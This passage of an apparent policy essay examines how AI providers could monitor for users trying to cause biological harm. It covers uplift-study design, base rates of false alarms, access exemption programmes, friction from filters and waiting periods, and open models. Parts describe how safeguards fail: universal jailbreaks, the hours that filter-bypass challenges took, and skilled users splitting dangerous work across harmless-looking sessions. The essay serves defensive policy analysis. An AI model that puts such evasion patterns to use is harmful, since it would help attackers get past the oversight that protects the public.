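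Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that the number of people in the AI group should be about one divided by the chance that the attacker would stop after a failed attempt. That means 100 people for a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of stopping, and two for someone with a 50% chance. The rule is useful for studying rare successes by determined people, but not for studying giving up.

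The starting rate in all these calculations comes from estimates about would-be attackers. People who volunteer an abandoned project may be about to resume it anyway, so researchers should first run a small pilot to see how many finish without extra help. Far fewer people finished the Active Site trial than Hong and colleagues had planned for.

### Stand-ins, changing models and ethics

A study of harmless projects can't measure what share of attackers would finish. A programmer building an application can ask friends for advice and has no reason to fear arrest, whereas an attacker might give up sooner because of fear or guilt, or keep going longer because of a grievance. The study might give a better idea of how much AI changes the share of attackers who finish, especially if the effect were similar for programmers, engineers and people restoring old furniture.

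Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing such stand-ins by describing each task with features, such as the expertise it needs and its time horizon, and then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. None of the 18 features in their example is the person's motivation. Researchers could add features such as whether people work alone and whether they care about the result. They would still have to assume that the pattern extends to attackers, because they could never test that.

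The models would also change during a year-long study. Even in the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, participants received two new sets of models, including GPT-5. Paskov and colleagues explain that if an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be fair, but it measures the effect of access to a changing service. If the update reaches only some people, the participants no longer receive the same treatment.

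In a study of abandoned projects, it may be better to let the models change than to freeze them, as many researchers would. The release of a better model is one reason people might return to a project, and freezing the models would remove that reason. The study could log which version each person used and start groups of volunteers at different times, so that a release doesn't reach everyone at the same stage.

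An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested studying products that companies release to some users before others. If the release order is unrelated to users' habits, researchers could compare how often each group returns to code it hasn't touched for six months. Such a study could include far more people than a trial, and no payments or appointments would keep them working.

The ethical problems are smaller than in a trial that imitates weapons work, because the projects are harmless and the model can keep its safeguards. Researchers would still need to screen the projects to avoid helping someone revive a dangerous one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends review by an ethics board and advice from outside experts for uplift studies in general. Privacy needs particular attention because the records would show when people worked, when they stopped and what they had failed to finish.

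## Which users monitoring should watch

An AI company can see from its logs when a user worked, stopped and came back, so it already has much of the data needed to study abandoned projects. It could also search those logs for dangerous users. What it should search for depends on whether it is more worried about beginners or about trained people who finally finish their projects.

### What each kind of user would look like

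A beginner has to keep asking about the dangerous work itself. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumed that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and the company repeated the assumption in February 2026. A method that gets past a model's safeguards only once is little use to someone who needs that much help, so Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", which work on almost any question in a subject without making the answers much worse.

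Long guidance also gives a filter more chances to catch a user. Suppose a filter catches each dangerous question with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If a beginner asks 30 such questions, the filter has a 96% chance of catching at least one. A trained person who gets stuck at three points might ask only three, which lowers the chance to 27%.

The trained person's other requests may be harmless in themselves, such as tidying data, summarising papers or writing ordinary code. The closest case in Anthropic's February report is an attacker who gets useful help by asking about apparently innocent topics. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it designed its filters to limit that tactic. That is a fair answer for a beginner trying to assemble dangerous knowledge from innocent pieces, but it doesn't cover someone who already has the knowledge and wants AI to do the tedious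 work.

Some enforcement rules would miss the trained person too. In a programme that gives academic researchers free credits, Anthropic takes action when an organisation's rate of prohibited prompts reaches a threshold. A beginner who broke the rules in 30 of 50 requests would have a rate of 60%, while a trained person who broke them in three of 1,000 would have a rate of 0.3%, and innocent requests from colleagues would lower that rate further.

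Anthropic concedes that a beginner might not need long guidance, and could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without more help from AI. The company expects its filters to reduce the risk in that case too, but is less confident. Its August report apparently argued that a single exchange is unlikely to help much because the models have poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz replies that an attacker may lack only one or two specific things, which one conversation could supply. His argument fits a trained person better than a beginner, who would usually run into another obstacle soon.

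### Who gets fewer restrictions

Filters that block dangerous biology also block a lot of ordinary biology, so companies relax them for professionals. This gives the freest access to trained people, who are the users of concern if AI raises misuse risk by helping capable people finish.

In February 2026 one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's real-time filters. A few hundred other users had exemptions, and US government staff with Secret or Top Secret clearance could use a separate service that didn't require the filters. Anthropic vets applicants by hand. In November 2025 it stopped exempting large organisations as a whole and began exempting individual employees who can show they need an exemption, although it still reviews each organisation's security. It also started to assess whether an applicant's work with Claude could substantially increase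 the overall risk of harm.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets similar rules. An organisation must prove its identity, name a research purpose that fits its mission, and keep to the uses OpenAI approves. It must also confirm that it has ways to report misconduct and basic controls on insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. One named person must watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme, and the organisation must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for documents, but the applicant supplies most of this information by filling in a form and ticking boxes.

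OpenAI has a separate programme for its specialised biology model, GPT‑Rosalind. OpenAI first limited the model to approved business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. These organisations must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure systems.

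Anthropic has gone further in restricting the public version of its best model. It launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, then changed the filters in August 2026 so that they interrupted about 85% fewer biology conversations. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme, developed with the US government, to give life science professionals access to the company's more capable Mythos-class models. Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for verified professionals.

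All these programmes mainly check whether someone has a real job that needs the model. That check excludes a former researcher who works alone and drops most projects, perhaps the closest match to the hypothesis. But it would probably admit an employed scientist with a private grievance. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, worked for the US Army and had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

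Still, few exempt people are likely to be attackers. If all 10,000 employees in Anthropic's largest exemption were as likely to attempt an attack as Righetti's biology PhDs, together they would make one attempt every 333 years. Outsiders may be the bigger problem, because they could steal exempt accounts. If one in 1,000 of those 10,000 employees' accounts leaked each year, ten would leak annually. Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use its models and looks for leaked credentials.

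Mistakes can also exempt far more people than vetting does. The gap in filtering on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted eleven months, The Next Web reports. It covered about 50,000 people, according to Mowshowitz. That is five times as many as the largest deliberate exemption, and nobody had vetted these people for that access.

### Why skill cannot be the trigger

Even if trained people are the danger, watching every user who shows advanced skill would mean watching people almost all of whom are innocent.

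Righetti estimates that there are 150,000 biologists with doctorates and 0.3 attempts a year per million of them, which comes to 0.045 attempts a year in total. Suppose a detector catches every attempt and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people each year. It would flag about 150 innocent biologists a year and one attacker every 22 years, which is more than 3,000 false alarms for each true one.

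| Group | Attempts a year | Innocent people flagged a year | False alarms per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.045 | 150 | 3,300 |
| Science graduates | 0.6 | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| Others | 2 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio is lowest for PhDs because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. If the two groups are equally likely to try, the ratio is 33,000 for both. Even at the top of Righetti's range for PhDs, 3 attempts per million, there are about 330 innocent people for each attacker.

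The same calculation works for any signal:

**odds after a flag = odds before × (share of attackers flagged ÷ share of innocent people flagged)**

Before any flag, the odds that a biologist with a doctorate is an attacker are about 1 to 3.3 million. The imagined detector flags every attacker and one innocent person in 1,000, so a flag raises the odds 1,000-fold, to about 1 to 3,300. A doctorate alone raises the odds at most tenfold over those for a science graduate. Skill shown in conversation is also weak evidence, since most people who discuss virology expertly are virologists.

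How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. A small team could read the records of 150 people a year, or about three a week. Banning them or reporting them to the police would be much harder to justify. The count is also based on one judgement per person per year. If each biologist had 100 conversations a year and the detector judged each one separately with the same error rate, it would raise 15,000 false alarms.

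The company would also have almost no way to find out whether the detector worked. Over ten years, the company would expect fewer than one attempt among all the world's biology PhDs, so it would learn almost nothing from a decade without catching anyone.

Monitoring skilled users is more practical in hacking than in biology because cyberattacks are common. If one in 1,000 people using AI for security testing were a criminal, the same detector would raise about one false alarm for each true one. Investigators would also see enough real cases to correct their mistakes.

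### Following a project over time

A second signal helps most if it is independent of the first. If each signal wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent biologists and caught every attacker, monitoring that required both would flag one innocent person every six or seven years, or about three for each attacker. But real signals overlap. If a tenth of the innocent people who triggered the first also triggered the second, monitoring would flag 15 innocent people a year, still more than 300 for each attacker.

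One possible signal is the pattern of requests across a whole project. The weapons engineers in Anthropic's September 2026 report split their work across many sessions, so no single session showed what they were building. A Russian buyer of military goods asked for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, each of which looked ordinary. In both cases, the purpose was easier to see from all the requests together.

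This is also the best way to notice a trained person who asks few dangerous questions. But a provider can only combine sessions that it has kept and can link to one person. One reseller's account in the September report served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its history would have looked like the work of a single user. Some business customers also pay for services that keep no data, partly to protect trade secrets.

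Linking users' sessions would intrude heavily on privacy, because the provider would have to store and analyse months of unpublished work by people who have done nothing wrong. Drug companies might keep their most valuable research off the service, and scientists might avoid unusual topics if they thought a strange combination would prompt an investigation. A provider could reduce these problems by linking sessions only after a filter had found something serious, but it would then miss projects in which every request looked harmless.

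In May 2025 Anthropic planned to use offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, with more time than a real-time filter has. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this because the results weren't "actionable enough". The system was mainly meant to find jailbreaks, so it might have missed trained people making ordinary requests. Even so, using it less means less of the kind of review that could follow a project after the conversation ends.

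Anthropic later gave more weight to records. In September it wrote that nobody can reliably tell what a user intends when technical work has both good and harmful uses. A filter that checks only the conversation therefore can't allow all the good uses and block all the harmful ones. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also wants to keep enough data to identify misuse, and to use information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate.

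Unlike the earlier search for jailbreaks, this approach makes the provider depend more on knowing who users are and where they work. That information is useful against resellers, but it is little help in detecting whether a real scientist has started to want to do serious harm.

### Noticing a return or sudden progress

The hypothesis also suggests a more specific signal: a technical project that someone abandoned and then resumed, or one that suddenly speeds up. Neither is suspicious by itself, because people often return to unfinished work, especially when a better model comes out, and customers pay for rapid progress.

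Suppose attackers were twice as likely as innocent scientists to resume an old project. If this signal were independent of the earlier detector's, adding it would reduce false alarms from about 3,300 per attacker to about 1,700, counting only attackers who resume. The detector would miss any attacker who worked without a break. Knowing that someone has resumed a project could help an investigator decide which already worrying project to read first, but it shouldn't be the reason to start an investigation.

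To notice that a user has returned after two years, a provider would have to keep records for at least that long. It would learn a lot about ordinary people's abandoned projects and difficult months. Innocent researchers who work in bursts, perhaps because of illness or childcare, would also attract more attention than colleagues with steady jobs.

### Stated intent and checks outside the model

A user's threat to kill people is much stronger evidence of danger than their skill. Most scientists never write one, so monitoring could greatly narrow its search by looking for users who make a clear threat and are able to carry it out. But careful attackers won't write threats, and some of the threats that monitoring finds will come from novelists, angry teenagers and people who study terrorism.

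This signal may work better for people whose motivation comes and goes than for determined ones. Someone who is furious one evening and back at routine work the next week is more likely to reveal a motive that a disciplined attacker would hide. But the threat and the technical work may be weeks apart, in conversations that look unrelated. To connect them, a provider would have to combine what people say about their private lives with what they do at work. Such checks would take little of researchers' time, but people in distress might stop talking honestly to a chatbot or to anyone else online.

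Some checks don't require reading conversations. Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This can catch a project when the buyer tries to get physical DNA, regardless of their skill or which AI model they used. The company sees an order instead of months of conversation, so the check intrudes less on privacy, though a sequence can still reveal a valuable commercial idea.

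Order checks also delay legitimate scientists who study dangerous organisms, and can burden small laboratories without staff to answer questions. They do nothing about hacking or most chemical work. A trained person with a plausible job may pass both the customer check and an AI company's vetting. Employers can more easily notice such a person, because they can see unexplained materials and work outside approved projects. This makes OpenAI's requirement for a named person to oversee access useful, although the requirement also gives employers more reason to watch their staff.

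### Whether friction works better on people who waver

A provider can slow attackers down without identifying them by adding friction, which is any extra delay or effort, such as a filter that interrupts work or a wait for approval. Friction should deter people with little persistence more than determined ones, and we can use Righetti's persistence curve to estimate by how much.

If about 1/T of people finish a project that takes T months, adding d months reduces the number of finishers by a fraction of d/(T + d). An extra month removes one finisher in 13 from a year-long project and one in four from a three-month project. The same delay therefore removes a larger share of finishers once AI has shortened a project, which is also when the hypothesis predicts that more people will finish.

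Breaking through safeguards can take weeks of spare time. In a public test of earlier filters, Anthropic asked people to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Someone with ten free hours a week would take five weeks to put in 50 hours. If that extended a three-month project to a little over four months, it would reduce the number of people who finish by more than a quarter.

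Those four people were unusually skilled at getting past filters, so most beginners would be held back by a lack of skill as well as by the time it takes. The filters have also changed since then. They might not hinder a trained person who needs only routine help, because those requests contain nothing to block.

Making users wait for approval may prevent some misuse, because intent can fade in the meantime. Suppose people with a passing wish to cause harm lose it at a constant rate, half of them within four weeks. About 29% would lose it during a two-week wait. If it takes two years for half of determined people to lose theirs, the same wait would stop about 1% of them.

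But a waiting period works only once if approval lasts indefinitely. Someone could apply during one bad month and still have access when the urge returned. To slow down such people, a provider could make access lapse after a few months without use. This would inconvenience scientists returning from leave, and it would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could simply keep the account active.

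Safeguards also deter innocent people with stalled projects. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". If all 150,000 biologists in Righetti's estimate had to wait two weeks, their waits would total nearly 5,800 years. Most would do other work in the meantime, but a lone scientist with a promising idea may lose interest as easily as an attacker does.

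Sending a risky question to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, is a milder form of friction. Suppose the best model speeds up a year-long project fourfold and the weaker one speeds it up threefold. With the weaker model, the project takes four months instead of three, which has the same effect on the persistence curve as a month's delay. Because the user still gets some help, both innocent scientists and attackers are less likely to give up.

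None of this has been tested directly on misuse. The figures assume that people give up after a certain amount of time, but a refusal might instead make them angry or scare them into stopping. Organised groups probably respond least to friction, as with the reseller that regained access to Claude within days. The friction is also no greater than the effort of finding another model.

### Open models and the case for watching beginners

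The main objection to relying on AI companies for monitoring is that once someone has downloaded an open model, the developer can't see what they ask or make them wait. Open models have recently been only months behind closed ones at hacking.

The objection is stronger for trained people than for beginners. A beginner needs a model good enough to replace missing expertise, and may need the best one available. A trained person who wants help with reading, coding and paperwork can often use a weaker model. Monitoring the best closed models could therefore limit AI more as a skill multiplier than as a time or motivation multiplier. Monitoring still has some value against capable people, because many of them in the September cases chose American models even when they had to get around regional restrictions.

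Another objection is that blocking beginners may prevent more harm, even if the hypothesis is partly right. In Righetti's scenario where AI helps everyone substantially, people without biology doctorates account for about 90% of the added risk. They are also easier to stop with a filter, because they need the dangerous information itself and have to ask for it repeatedly.

Blocking an answer also burdens users much less than investigating them. A filter that wrongly refused one question from each of 20,000 science graduates would waste perhaps a few minutes of each person's time. Investigating them would mean reading the private conversations of all 20,000 to find fewer than one attacker a year. A provider can therefore accept far more false alarms from a filter than from a system that flags people for investigation, which favours broad limits on dangerous content even if trained people turn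 out to be the greater threat.
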